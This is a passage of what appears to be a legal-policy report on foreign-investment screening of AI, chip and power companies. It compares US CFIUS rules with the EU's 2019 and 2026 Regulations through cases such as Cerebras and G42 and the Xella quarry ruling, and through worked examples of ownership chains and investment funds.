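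An outdated example in the regulation seems to contradict this. In the example, a 4 per cent stake with an observer's seat in a maker of critical technology is reviewable but needs no filing, because the company does not make the technology for certain listed industries. That industry test comes from the January 2020 rule on GovInfo. The government replaced it with the export-licence test later that year but left the example in place, so an investor who relied on the example today could miss a required filing.

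The filing duty is strongest for chips. Data-centre and power companies can take foreign minority investors with board seats without filing, if they make no critical technology and no foreign state meets both percentage thresholds. The same is true of a model developer that qualifies only because of its data.

### Effective participation in the European Union

The European Union's 2026 Regulation applies the same test to stakes of every size. To meet the test in Article 2(1), a foreign investor must make capital available to a company in the EU, aim for "lasting and direct links" with it, and gain effective participation in its management or control.

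Recital 15 explains the last phrase. Decisive influence, meaning the power to set the company's commercial policy alone or jointly, is always enough. Lesser influence may be enough if the investor can "materially impact" the company's commercial policy, behaviour or decisions. The recital lists shareholding, voting rights, contracts, leverage from supplier relationships and significant board representation as possible sources of that influence.

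The EU test reaches some investments that the American test for covered investments misses. Suppose a foreign cloud company buys 6 per cent of a European model developer that trains all its models on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company takes no board seat and asks for no documents. Under the American test, it would have none of the rights that make an investment covered. In the EU, an authority could count the developer's dependence on the servers when deciding whether the cloud company participates effectively in the developer's management.

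The cloud company could reasonably answer that its leverage comes from the server contract, which would exist without the shares, whereas Article 2(1) requires the investment to enable the participation. A recital can guide how an article is read but cannot extend its scope. No court has ruled on the point, since the Regulation does not yet apply. The authority's case would be stronger if the two sides signed the contract and the share purchase together, or if the shares made it harder for the developer to change suppliers.

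The European test may also miss investments that CFIUS can reach. An investor with 2 per cent of a chip designer, a board observer's seat and access to technical documents has made a covered investment in the United States. In the EU, an investor who only observes meetings and reads documents does not clearly participate in management or control, and the recital refers to "significant" board representation. The American test is better if the main concern is technology leaking, while the European test is better suited to concerns about pressure on the company.

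The 2019 Regulation, which applies until January 2028, defines foreign direct investment slightly more loosely, as investment that aims at lasting and direct links, "including" investment that enables effective participation. The new definition drops "including", so effective participation becomes a requirement instead of an example.

### Thresholds in four countries

National laws define these general terms with numerical thresholds. The table shows when a buyer from outside the EU needed clearance in a sensitive sector under four countries' rules in 2025.

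| Country | Stake that triggers screening | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 per cent for critical infrastructure; 20 per cent for AI, chips and other listed technologies | Votes |
| France | 25 per cent, or 10 per cent of a listed company; control at any percentage | Votes |
| Spain | 10 per cent, or control | Share capital |
| Italy | 10 per cent, if the investment is worth at least €1 million; again at 15, 20, 25 and 50 per cent | Votes or share capital |

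An 8 per cent stake in a chip designer falls below all of these percentages. A 20 per cent stake in a power company meets the threshold in Spain and Italy, in Germany if the company counts as critical infrastructure, and in France only if the company is listed on a stock exchange.

The last column matters more for layered investments than the numbers do. An investor who swaps voting shares for non-voting ones can drop below the German and French thresholds without giving up any money or profit. The swap does not work in Spain or Italy, where 10 per cent of the capital is enough to trigger a review.

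The German government can also review a holding below the threshold if extra board seats, vetoes or information rights give the investor influence comparable to that of a holder at the threshold. An investor with many non-voting shares but none of these rights would still fall outside review.

It is unclear how far these thresholds will still apply under the 2026 Regulation. Recital 20 allows member states to set voting thresholds that trigger screening. But Article 4(15) requires prior approval for every foreign investment in the common minimum scope, and Article 2(1) defines a foreign investment by effective participation, with no percentage. A foreign investor that buys 15 per cent of an unlisted French chip designer and gains two board seats would fall below the French threshold but would appear to need approval under Article 4(15). The safer reading is that a state may use a percentage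 as a first filter but must also cover effective participation below it, because a recital cannot override an article. Investors will need national guidance before January 2028.

### Portfolio investments

Recital 14 excludes portfolio investments, meaning purchases of securities "intended purely for financial investment" by an investor who does not intend to influence the company's management or control. An authority can only infer the investor's intention from its conduct and other interests. A pension fund that holds 3 per cent of every large chip company will have little trouble showing that its investment is purely financial, but a state-owned fund that holds 3 per cent of a chip designer may find this harder if the fund's sister company is the designer's main customer.

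The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) treats even these purchases as a possible risk. Its section on defence, space and other high-risk industries warns of losing ownership and control through foreign acquisitions, "including in certain cases through portfolio acquisitions". The Commission said it would work with supervisory authorities to monitor portfolio investments in areas of high risk to economic security. Osborne Clarke's *New EU economic‑security roadmap resets the bar for foreign investment into Europe* (2025) describes this as the first such monitoring and suggests the targets are hedge funds and asset managers.

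The announcement is only a plan, and the Commission set no date for it, although it gave dates for several other measures in the same document. The 2026 Regulation, which the EU adopted six months later, keeps portfolio investments outside its scope and creates no system for monitoring them. Any arrangement with supervisors would therefore have to use other powers, and it would provide information but no authority to stop a purchase.

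Supervisors relying on the EU's existing disclosure rules would find a hedge fund's stake in a listed chip maker more easily than a sovereign fund's investment in a start-up. The rules require large shareholders in listed companies to disclose when their share of the votes crosses certain thresholds, starting at 5 per cent in most cases. They don't cover private companies, which include many AI developers, and they count votes, so a large non-voting stake can go undisclosed.

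### Cerebras and G42

An American case shows how much the type of share can matter. Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs very large AI processors. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), G42 paid $40 million in 2021 for about 1 per cent of Cerebras.

G42 mattered far more as a customer. The Deep Dive reports that it provided $65.1 million of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, or 83 per cent of the total. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reports that G42 then agreed to buy 22.9 million more shares. NBC Miami gives the price as $335 million, which G42 was to pay by 15 April 2025.

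The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale of voting shares. Officials in Washington were already worried about G42. According to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025), G42 had close ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei until Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. To get the investment approved, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States. Officials still feared that a company in the Gulf could give China access to advanced American chips.

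Cerebras and G42 then changed the deal so that G42 would take non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS had no power to review such a purchase. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw their notice. That same month Cerebras disclosed the arrangement in its filing for an initial public offering. The listing stalled, and in March 2025 AGBI reported that Cerebras was still waiting on CFIUS.

On 31 March 2025, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). It is unclear whether CFIUS accepted that it had no power over the revised purchase or reviewed the purchase and found the risk acceptable. EnterpriseAM's report on the non-voting shares follows Cerebras in treating clearance as unnecessary, but a later EnterpriseAM report says CFIUS cleared the deal after an investigation, once G42's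 stake carried no votes and no influence on the board. Only a finding that CFIUS had no power over the purchase would support the claim that non-voting shares take an investor outside the law. Because CFIUS cases are confidential, a lawyer advising the next investor cannot tell which account is right.

Later in 2025, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion and withdrew its plans for a public offering. When it prepared a new filing that December, G42 was no longer listed among its investors. Reuters reported, in a story carried by WDEZ, that it could not learn why. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows no non-voting common shares outstanding at the end of 2025, so G42 did not hold the planned stake in that form at that time. It is not clear from these accounts whether G42 ever completed the purchase.

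The public offering went ahead in May 2026, when Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, for $5.55 billion before costs (Cerebras, 2026). The share price rose by almost 70 per cent on the first day of trading, according to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Cerebras still depended on the Emirates for revenue after G42's shares had gone. EnterpriseAM, citing the 2026 prospectus, reports that UAE entities supplied 86 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. G42 supplied 24 per cent, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, a research university in Abu Dhabi, supplied 62 per cent. In 2024, G42 alone had supplied 85 per cent.

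Cerebras also still had a shareholder with a link to Abu Dhabi. *Principal Stockholders*, a copy of a section of Cerebras's April 2026 prospectus, lists the investment firm Alpha Wave as holding more than 5 per cent, all in voting shares. The general partner of one of Alpha Wave's three vehicles is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. This link does not make the stake a danger, and the prospectus suggests that an Alpha Wave executive in New York may direct the votes. But a review of G42's shares alone would not have covered Alpha Wave's stake.

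### What non-voting shares leave untouched

Giving up votes does not by itself end CFIUS's power over an investment in a company like Cerebras, which is very probably a TID US business because of its chips. The covered-investment test depends on whether the investment brings technical access, a board role or a part in decisions, regardless of votes. CFIUS can therefore still review a non-voting investment that comes with an observer's seat. The change to G42's shares would have helped the companies' argument mainly by making control harder to allege.

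G42 is also a customer, which makes the question of access harder. A buyer of advanced computing systems may learn much about how they work and what the next generation will do. If that information comes through the purchase contract, the parties can say that the investment did not provide it. An official could answer that a company is likely to tell more to a customer who also owns a tenth of it. The regulation has no rule for separating what a foreign company learns as a customer from what it learns as an investor.

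A non-voting share earns the same dividend as a voting one and gives its holder the same interest in the company's success or sale. Ownership and voting power can differ widely. After Cerebras's public offering, its Class B shares, with 20 votes each, carried about 99.2 per cent of the voting power. The 30 million Class A shares sold to the public made up roughly 14 per cent of the equity but carried less than 1 per cent of the votes.

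Non-voting shares can also turn into voting ones. Under Cerebras's new charter, a non-voting Class N share becomes a Class A share with one vote when its holder transfers it, unless the transfer is to an affiliate or the holder gives notice that the share should stay non-voting. The original holder gains no votes, but can sell shares that will carry votes for the buyer. When shares might convert later, CFIUS considers how soon they could convert, whether the investor controls the conversion, and whether the resulting rights can be determined in advance. It may disregard rights that depend on a distant event outside the investor's control, but may count them from the start if the investor can convert at will in six months.

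An investor's voting interest can differ from its economic interest, so a CFIUS declaration must give each separately, along with the holdings in each class of share. But an investor who decides that a non-voting purchase needs no filing never has to provide those figures.

The European result might be different on the same facts. If Cerebras were a European company after January 2028, its chip design would bring it within the common minimum scope. An authority could argue that G42 was able to materially affect the company's commercial policy, because it supplied more than four-fifths of the company's revenue and was buying a large block of shares. G42 would struggle to describe the shares as a purely financial investment. It could still argue that its influence came from its orders and not from its investment, and the authority would need evidence connecting the two.

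### Whether passive money brings influence

Investors who give up votes and board seats often say they have only bought a share of future profits. This fairly describes a small holder in a large listed company. It is less convincing for an investor in a private company that has to raise money repeatedly, as AI developers and chip designers often do.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year more than it earns, and a foreign fund supplied 40 per cent of its last financing in return for non-voting shares. The developer will need more money within a year or two. If the fund declines to invest again, other investors may suspect a problem and demand a lower price. Knowing this, the founders may avoid a decision that would upset the fund, such as moving a planned data centre out of the fund's home country, even though nobody from the fund has asked for anything. The fund has no legal right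 to influence the company, and there may be no meeting or message for an investigator to find.

The usual reply is that founders and other investors hold the votes and can refuse a foreign shareholder's demands. At Cerebras, partners from three early American investors, Benchmark, Eclipse and Foundation Capital, sit on the board. Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) reports that Benchmark held about 8.1 per cent of the shares after the offering. These investors had their own money at stake, so they had strong reason to resist a foreign shareholder who wanted something bad for the business.

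That reply shows that a passive investor cannot give orders, but the company may still follow the investor's wishes, because the people with the votes also want the next funding round to succeed. The other shareholders will resist a demand that hurts the business. They might accept a request that does them little harm even if it matters to national security, such as changing which foreign customer receives the company's chips first.

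A better reason to doubt the investor's influence is that the company may have other sources of money. G42's planned $335 million was more than the $268 million that Benchmark invested across all its rounds, so it would have mattered to Cerebras in 2024. By the end of 2025 Cerebras had raised $1.1 billion from other sources, and its public offering brought in more than sixteen times G42's planned amount. Once a company can sell shares to thousands of buyers, a single non-voting holder has little leverage over it. A passive investor's influence is therefore greatest when the company is private, short of cash and reliant on a few large backers, and it can fade within a year or two.

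Throughout, Cerebras depended more on revenue from customers than on investment. In a strong market, a company can replace an investor fairly quickly, but a chip company that loses a customer with four-fifths of its sales may not survive long enough to find another. American customers use similar arrangements. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to a multi-year deal with Cerebras worth more than $20 billion, and it also holds a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares. Combining large orders with non-voting equity is thus ordinary in this industry, and treating every foreign example as suspect would catch many harmless deals.

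The United States could still cover the important cases with a narrower rule. It could require a filing when a foreign-government-backed investor buys a substantial economic stake, with or without voting rights, in a TID US business that already gets a large share of its revenue or recent funding from that investor. Companies know these figures, so they could apply the rule without guessing at anyone's intentions. CFIUS would also need the power to review these investments, because under the present test companies would have to report purchases that the committee might have no authority to stop.

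## How the foreign owner is traced through a chain of companies

All the tests so far apply only to foreign investors, but the company that signs the purchase contract is often local. A foreign government's fund can buy into an American chip designer through a Delaware company, or into a German one through a Dutch company. US law follows control up the chain, however many companies it includes. The EU's 2019 Regulation mostly stops at the direct buyer, but the 2026 Regulation will go further up the chain from January 2028.

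### Foreign persons and foreign entities in the United States

CFIUS can review only investments by a "foreign person". The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers foreign nationals, foreign governments and foreign entities, as well as any entity that one of them controls or could control. It also covers any entity that a foreign person controls, so it applies through any number of companies. If a Chinese citizen controls a Hong Kong company, which controls a Delaware company, which controls a second Delaware company, all three companies are foreign persons. For the same reason, CFIUS could review HieFo's purchase of EMCORE's chip business even though HieFo is a Delaware company.

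Control has its usual CFIUS meaning here, so a dominant minority of the votes can be enough at each link. Suppose a foreign fund owns 30 per cent of a holding company, the holding company owns 40 per cent of a Delaware buyer, and all the other shareholders are small and scattered. The fund's economic share of the buyer is only 12 per cent (0.30 × 0.40), but if each stake gives control, the buyer is a foreign person. Control can also exist without shares. In one of the regulation's examples, a company is a foreign person solely because a foreign state has a legal right to appoint its board.

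The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines the narrower category of "foreign entity" as a company or other body formed under foreign law that either has its principal place of business outside the United States or trades its shares mainly on foreign exchanges. A company is exempt if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. The burden of proof is on the company, so an offshore company that cannot trace its shareholders remains a foreign entity.

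The principal place of business is where a company's managers direct its activities. An unlisted Cayman Islands company that executives run from California is therefore not a foreign entity, though it is a foreign person if a foreigner controls it. If a company's latest filing with any government placed its headquarters abroad, CFIUS treats that location as the principal place of business unless the company can show that it has since moved to the United States.

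A company can be a foreign person even if Americans own most of it. In another example, unrelated foreign investors hold 45 per cent of a company formed abroad and Americans hold the rest. The company is a foreign person only if one of the foreign investors controls it.

These definitions leave a gap for companies formed in the United States. Suppose ten unconnected foreign investors, each from a different country, own equal shares of a Delaware company. The company is not a foreign entity, because it was not formed abroad, and it is not a foreign person, because none of the investors controls it. If it bought an American model developer outright, CFIUS could not treat the company as a foreign buyer. CFIUS could still examine the individual owners, because a covered investment can be indirect. An owner that gained a role in the developer's decisions about sensitive data might have made such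 an investment.

### What counts as a parent

CFIUS uses a separate concept, the "parent", when it counts percentages along a chain. A parent holds at least half of a company's votes, or has a right to at least half of its profits or of its assets on dissolution. A general partner or managing member is also a parent, whatever its share. If a company's parent has its own parent, that higher entity is also a parent of the company.

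One of the regulation's examples shows how far this departs from economic ownership. Corporation P holds 50 per cent of S, which holds 50 per cent of Y, which holds 50 per cent of Z. P is Z's parent, although its economic share of Z is 12.5 per cent (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50). P also holds 50 per cent of R, which holds 40 per cent of X. P's economic share of X is larger, at 20 per cent, but P is not X's parent because R holds less than half of X.

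A company can have two parents at once. If one investor holds 60 per cent of the votes and another has a right to 80 per cent of the profits, both are parents, even if the second has no votes.

### The 25 and 49 per cent tests

A state-backed investor must file if it acquires at least 25 per cent of the target's votes and a foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the investor's. Both holdings can be indirect. Officials calculate an indirect holding by multiplying the percentages along the chain, but they count a parent's interest in its subsidiary as 100 per cent. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, only the state's share in the general partner counts towards the 49 per cent.

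eCFR gives two worked chains. In both, a foreign state owns part of Corporation B, which owns part of Corporation A, which buys into an American company.

| Step | Chain that triggers a filing | Chain that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| State's votes in B | 75% | 75% |
| B's votes in A | 51%, counted as 100% because B is A's parent | 49%, counted as 49% |
| State's votes in A | 75% × 100% = 75% | 75% × 49% = 36.75% |
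| Votes A buys in the target | 30% | 30% |
| At least 49% of the investor? | Yes | No |
| At least 25% of the target? | Yes | Yes |
| Filing required on this ground? | Yes | No |

A drop of two percentage points in a shareholding in the middle of the chain cuts the state's counted interest by more than half. The drop might not change who runs Corporation A, because a shareholder with 49 per cent usually has control if the other shares are spread among many holders. CFIUS could then review either purchase, but the parties would have to report only one.

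The result in the second chain depends more on the official example than on the wording of the rule. The state is B's parent because it owns 75 per cent of B, and the rule counts any interest of a parent as 100 per cent. On this reading, the state's interest in A would be 100 per cent of B's 49 per cent, which is exactly enough to require a filing. The official example uses 75 per cent instead, which puts the interest below the threshold. An investor can cite the example, but one this close to the threshold has good reason to file anyway.

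An investor can also fall short by a smaller margin. Suppose a state owns all of a sovereign fund, the fund has 48 per cent of the votes in a Luxembourg holding company, and the holding company buys 40 per cent of an American power company. The state's interest in the holding company is 100 per cent of 48 per cent, or 48 per cent, which is one point below the 49 per cent threshold. If the fund is treated as the investor instead, its indirect interest in the power company is 48 per cent of 40 per cent, or 19.2 per cent, which is also too low to require a filing.

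Non-voting capital is less useful for avoiding this duty in the middle of a chain than at the end. The January 2020 version of the rule counted a parent's "voting interest" as 100 per cent, but an amendment that September removed the word "voting". A state fund with a right to half the profits of an intermediate company is that company's parent, and the present text appears to count its interest as 100 per cent even if the fund holds few votes.

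### Excepted investors from four allied states

Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which CFIUS lists as "excepted foreign states", are exempt from the rules on non-controlling stakes. No EU or Gulf state is on the list. According to the US Treasury's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?*, the US government chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for their intelligence-sharing and defence-industrial ties with the United States. It added New Zealand in January 2022 on similar grounds. CFIUS can still review deals that give investors from any of the four states control, as Goulston & Storrs' *Final Regulations Go Into Effect for CFIUS Jurisdiction Expansion* points out.

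A company does not qualify just because it is British or Canadian. Under the 2020 text, the company and each of its parents must meet all of these conditions:

- it was formed, and has its principal place of business, in an excepted state or the United States;
- at least 75 per cent of its directors, and 75 per cent of its board observers, are American or come from excepted states and hold no other disqualifying nationality;
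- every foreign investor with 10 per cent or more of its votes, profits or assets, or with possible control, comes from an excepted state;
- investors from excepted states or the United States hold a majority of it if its shares trade mainly in one of those countries, and at least 80 per cent if they do not.

An unlisted London company might be 84 per cent British-owned, with two Abu Dhabi state funds holding 6 per cent each and a Norwegian investor holding the other 4 per cent. It would pass the 80 per cent test but fail the 10 per cent test, because CFIUS adds together the holdings of bodies belonging to the same state, and the Abu Dhabi funds together hold 12 per cent.

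The British exception also excludes the Overseas Territories and Crown Dependencies. A British pension fund that buys through a company formed in Jersey, Bermuda or the Cayman Islands loses the exception, even if everyone in the chain is British. These are common places to form investment vehicles, so the exception helps layered investors less than the list of countries suggests.

An excepted investor can lose that status after the purchase. If it moves its headquarters to a non-excepted country within three years, for example, CFIUS treats it as not excepted from the date the purchase was completed. But it does not lose its status retroactively if new shareholders push it past the ownership limits. A British company could buy 5 per cent of an American chip designer with an observer's seat, then sell 40 per cent of itself to a Gulf fund a year later, and the original purchase would stay exempt.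 To review the Gulf fund's stake, CFIUS would have to treat it as a new, indirect investment in the chip designer and find that it carried reviewable rights.

The Treasury also expects to introduce a fast track in 2027 for frequent filers whom officials have vetted in advance (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). The fast track's stated aim is to streamline reviews, which is different from exempting investors from them.

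### Xella and the Hungarian quarry

The leading European case on indirect ownership arose when Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building products, tried to buy all the shares in Janes és Társa, a Hungarian company that quarries gravel, sand and clay. Xella was already the quarry's most important customer, according to GvW (2023).

The buyer, Xella Magyarország, was a Hungarian company. A German company owned it, and a Luxembourg company owned the German one. The group's holding company above them was in Bermuda, outside the EU, but ultimately belonged to an Irish national.

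Hungarian law let the responsible minister stop foreign investors from acquiring "strategic" companies. It counted EU companies as foreign if investors from outside the EU had "majority control" of them, as White & Case's *European Court of Justice rules foreign investment screening cannot be used* explains. The minister prohibited the purchase on the ground of "national interest", a term in Hungary's 2020 screening act, according to CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ Gives its Judgment in the Xella Case*. The minister cited concern about the supply of raw materials to builders in the region. Xella challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law was compatible with EU law.

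The Court answered on 13 July 2023, in its first ruling on the scope of the 2019 Regulation (Milek, 2023, *FDI Screening Regulation and ‘Indirect’ Foreign Direct Investments*). The Regulation defines a foreign investor as a person from outside the EU or a company formed under the law of a non-EU country. Xella Magyarország was neither, so the Regulation did not apply to its purchase, even though it had a Bermuda parent. The only exception is for circumvention, and the Court saw no sign of that here.

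The Court then considered freedom of establishment, the treaty right of EU companies to set up or take over businesses in other member states. This freedom applies to a national law that stops an EU company from buying a strategic business because a non-EU company has majority control of the buyer (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). A company formed under a member state's law and based in the EU has this right wherever its shareholders come from. Hungary's prohibition therefore restricted this freedom and had to be justified.

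Hungary could justify the restriction only by showing a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In earlier cases the Court had accepted that secure supplies of energy and telecommunications qualify. It refused to extend this to gravel, sand and clay for a regional building industry (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22*, 2023). It also doubted that there was a serious threat, since these materials are cheap relative to the cost of transporting them and the new owner was unlikely to ship them abroad.

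The quarry was a weak case for a national-security veto, and Hungary might well have lost even if the 2019 Regulation had applied. The ruling on the Regulation's scope matters much more for AI. Suppose a foreign-state fund has a long-established subsidiary in the Netherlands, and the subsidiary buys 30 per cent of a French chip designer. The 2019 Regulation gives other member states and the Commission no right to comment, although they could if the fund bought the same shares directly. France can review the purchase under its own law, but it has to respect the Dutch company's freedom of establishment.

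The Court's approach is defensible because a subsidiary with factories and staff in the EU is part of the EU economy, and the single market would not work well if governments could treat companies differently based on their shareholders. But a non-EU parent can instruct its subsidiary to do what the parent would have done itself, so the security risk may be the same.

### Subsidiaries under the 2026 Regulation

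The European Union accepted that second argument in the 2026 Regulation. From 17 January 2028, foreign investment includes investment made through a "subsidiary in the Union", meaning a company formed in a member state that a foreign investor controls directly or indirectly, through any number of other companies. The Dutch subsidiary's purchase would need prior approval, because chip design falls within the common minimum scope and a 30 per cent stake would very likely bring effective participation.

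The EU also changed the law's legal basis. The 2019 Regulation rested on the EU's power over foreign trade. The new one also rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. One EU company's purchase of another is easier to regulate under Article 114 than under the trade power.

Under the new EU law, Xella's purchase would count as a foreign investment. The Bermuda company is a foreign investor because of where it was formed, even though its owner is Irish. The US exempts companies that its own nationals own through an offshore entity, but the EU has no equivalent exemption. Hungary could screen the purchase only if its national law covered quarries for ordinary building materials, which are outside the EU's common minimum scope. The new law also preserves the treaty freedoms, so a veto over a gravel quarry would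 probably fail again.

The 2026 Regulation does not define "control". Its recitals discuss decisive influence, but only the investor's influence over the target. An authority could apply the same standard to the link between investor and subsidiary, and EU merger law uses a similar one. Article 5 describes control by a foreign government more broadly, including "significant funding" and state-appointed directors. That description helps determine which investments a member state must notify to the others, but a state-funded buyer could argue that the description does not determine whether the buyer is a subsidiary.

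A corporate group can also reorganise its own chain without selling anything. The 2026 Regulation exempts these reorganisations if the beneficial owner stays the same, unless the group adds a company from a non-EU country not already represented in the chain above the target. If a US group owns a Spanish chip designer through a Luxembourg company and adds a Singapore company between them, the exemption does not apply. One reason, according to the recitals, is that an added company might have to share information with its home country's intelligence services.

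### Beneficial owners and opaque structures

Article 2(6) defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who owns or controls the investor or the target, directly or indirectly. The definition also includes a person who ultimately benefits from the investment, or on whose behalf someone else makes or controls it. This covers the beneficiaries of a trust and a person who invests through a front. When no natural person can be identified, as with many listed companies, the beneficial owner is the highest identifiable company, body or trust in the chain. The definition sets no minimum percentage, whereas EU anti-money-laundering law generally sets the threshold at 25 per cent.

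A foreign beneficial owner does not by itself make an investment foreign. Suppose an Irish trustee runs an Irish company for the benefit of a family in Dubai and makes all the decisions independently. The family is the beneficial owner, but no foreign investor controls the company, so its purchases would seem to fall outside the 2026 Regulation. If the trustee instead follows the family's instructions, the family controls the company indirectly and the Regulation covers the purchases. An authority would need evidence of those instructions, because the profits would go to the family either way.

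Once an investment is within scope, the authority must consider whether the beneficial owner is likely to pursue a foreign government's policy objectives, and must give the owner's name to the other member states if it notifies the investment. It must also consider whether the investor has an "opaque ownership structure", meaning that ownership or control is unclear, concealed or hard to establish, for example because of nominee shareholders or multiple layers of companies.

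Under EU rules, unclear ownership is only a risk factor. An EU buyer that cannot explain who owns it is not treated as foreign by default, so an authority may have to establish foreign control before it can count the unclear ownership against the buyer. The US rule is stricter for companies formed abroad, which count as foreign unless they can show otherwise.

### Several foreign owners and no controller

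In another example, a Dutch holding company has four shareholders. An American, an Emirati and a Japanese investor each have 24 per cent of the votes, and the Dutch founder has the remaining 28 per cent. The shareholders have no voting agreement, and different majorities form on different issues. The holding company buys 30 per cent of a French developer of models with systemic risk and takes two board seats.

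Non-EU investors own 72 per cent of the Dutch buyer, but none of them controls it. It is therefore not a foreign investor's subsidiary, and the recitals of the 2026 Regulation exclude investments by "other Union investors", so the Regulation does not require approval. Under US law, by contrast, the Dutch company would be a foreign entity, while a Delaware company with the same owners might not be.

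| Buyer with mostly foreign owners, none in control | Buying in the United States | Buying in the EU after 17 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | Not a foreign person | Foreign investor |
| Dutch company | Foreign person, unless Americans own most of it | Outside the 2026 Regulation |

An authority could challenge the claim that nobody has control. If each of the three investors could veto the budget and the business plan, they might control the company jointly with the founder. The definition refers to control by "a foreign investor", in the singular, but it can naturally be read to include joint control, since the recitals treat joint decisive influence as sufficient elsewhere. Low attendance could also give one investor control, because a shareholder with 24 per cent can win every vote if holders of most of the other shares stay away. And if two of the investors belonged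 to the same government, it would hold 48 per cent through them, which could well be enough for control.

The gap is easier to defend when the owners are independent of each other. A foreign government with a quarter of the votes cannot make the Dutch company do what it wants, and the other owners would lose money if the company sacrificed its own interests. Their independence is less of a safeguard for information, because the Emirati investor might have a director on the Dutch company's board who hears what the Dutch company's two directors at the developer have learned. CFIUS could review that kind of access as an indirect covered investment if the developer were a TID US business with critical technology. The European test has no equivalent because it depends on control of the buyer.

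National law can narrow the gap. If a non-EU investor holds enough votes in a company, Germany attributes that company's votes in a German target to the investor. For AI and chip targets, the threshold is 20 per cent at both levels. If the developer were German and in the sensitive category, each of the three foreign investors would count as acquiring the full 30 per cent, rather than 24 per cent of it. Germany would still have to justify any restriction under the standard in *Xella*, because the actual buyer is a Dutch company.

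### Deals completed before 17 January 2028

The new rule on subsidiaries has the same cut-off date as the rest of the 2026 Regulation. The 2019 Regulation continues to apply to direct foreign investments already completed or under screening on 17 January 2028. It covers purchases through EU subsidiaries only in cases of circumvention, so other such purchases that were completed or under screening on that date remain under national law alone, even after the 2026 Regulation takes effect.

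Suppose a sovereign fund buys into two European chip designers on 10 January 2028, one directly and one through its Dutch subsidiary. If nobody is screening the direct purchase, other member states and the Commission have 15 months to comment on it under the 2019 Regulation, but they have no such right over the subsidiary's purchase. An investor planning an indirect acquisition therefore has a reason to complete it early. A deal is complete when the last condition set by the parties is met, not when they sign it.

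The circumvention exception is narrow. Article 3(6) of the 2019 Regulation requires states with screening mechanisms to take measures against circumvention. The Regulation's recitals extend this to EU buyers with ultimate owners outside the EU, where investors use "artificial arrangements that do not reflect economic reality". Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check Out My Gravel Pit* (2023) describes such cases as exceptional. A plausible example is a Luxembourg company with no staff, set up a month before the deal to hide a foreign buyer, but the exception does not cover a cloud company's Irish subsidiary with a thousand employees. A foreign group with a large European business can therefore invest through that business more freely than a newcomer can.

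Many member states already screen these purchases under their own laws. France, for example, treats a French company as a foreign investor if foreigners control it. Governments can still use such laws after *Xella*, but they must show a serious threat whenever they restrict a purchase by an EU company. A serious threat should be easier to show for a power station or a data centre that hospitals depend on than for a quarry. The outcome is harder to predict for a developer whose model mainly writes advertising copy, because the government would have to show what society would lose if the foreign owner misused its position.

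## Investment funds and special purpose vehicles

In a chain of ordinary companies, whoever supplies most of the money usually has most of the votes, but in an investment fund, limited partners can supply nearly all the money while the general partner makes every decision. Under US rules, a fund's nationality depends mainly on who makes the decisions, so a foreign government can pay for most of a stake in an American AI company through a fund that CFIUS does not regard as foreign.

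### From commitment to shareholding

Suppose a firm in New York is raising a $1 billion venture fund. It forms a limited partnership, perhaps in Delaware or the Cayman Islands, and a separate company to serve as general partner. Each investor signs the partnership agreement and commits a fixed sum. A foreign sovereign wealth fund commits $600 million, and American pension funds and universities commit the rest. A large investor may negotiate extra rights in a side letter, a private contract with the general partner.

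The limited partners pay later, as the general partner finds companies to invest in. If the general partner decides to invest $100 million in a model developer, it calls on the sovereign fund for $60 million of that. The partnership, or a special purpose vehicle beneath it, becomes the shareholder, and the general partner votes the shares.

An AI company may want more money than one fund can supply. Suppose the developer is raising $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion, including the new money. The New York firm invests $100 million from its fund and offers the other $400 million to its limited partners as a co-investment, an extra investment in a single company alongside the fund. The limited partners invest through a special purpose vehicle that the firm also manages. If the sovereign fund takes $300 million of the co-investment, it has supplied $360 million in total, including its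 share of the fund's investment. This is 72 per cent of the round and gives it a 7.2 per cent economic interest in the developer. It has no votes in the developer, whose list of shareholders shows only the New York firm's fund and the vehicle.

### Why a fund with mostly foreign money may not be foreign

A fund is a foreign person if it is a foreign entity or if a foreign person controls it. Under *Principal place of business* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a fund is located in the place from which its general partner directs it. A Cayman partnership run from New York is therefore not a foreign entity, unless it has told another government that its head office is abroad. Cleary Gottlieb's *Is Your U.S.-Sponsored Private Equity Fund a Foreign Person for CFIUS Purposes* (2021) warns that a fund may have done so for tax reasons.

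The Treasury added this definition in 2020 after commenters asked it to focus on foreign control of funds rather than foreign equity in them. Officials expected the definition to largely do this for funds that Americans manage in the United States, according to the Federal Register. The NVCA, the trade association for American venture capital firms, welcomed the definition because many of its members run their funds this way (NVCA 2020).

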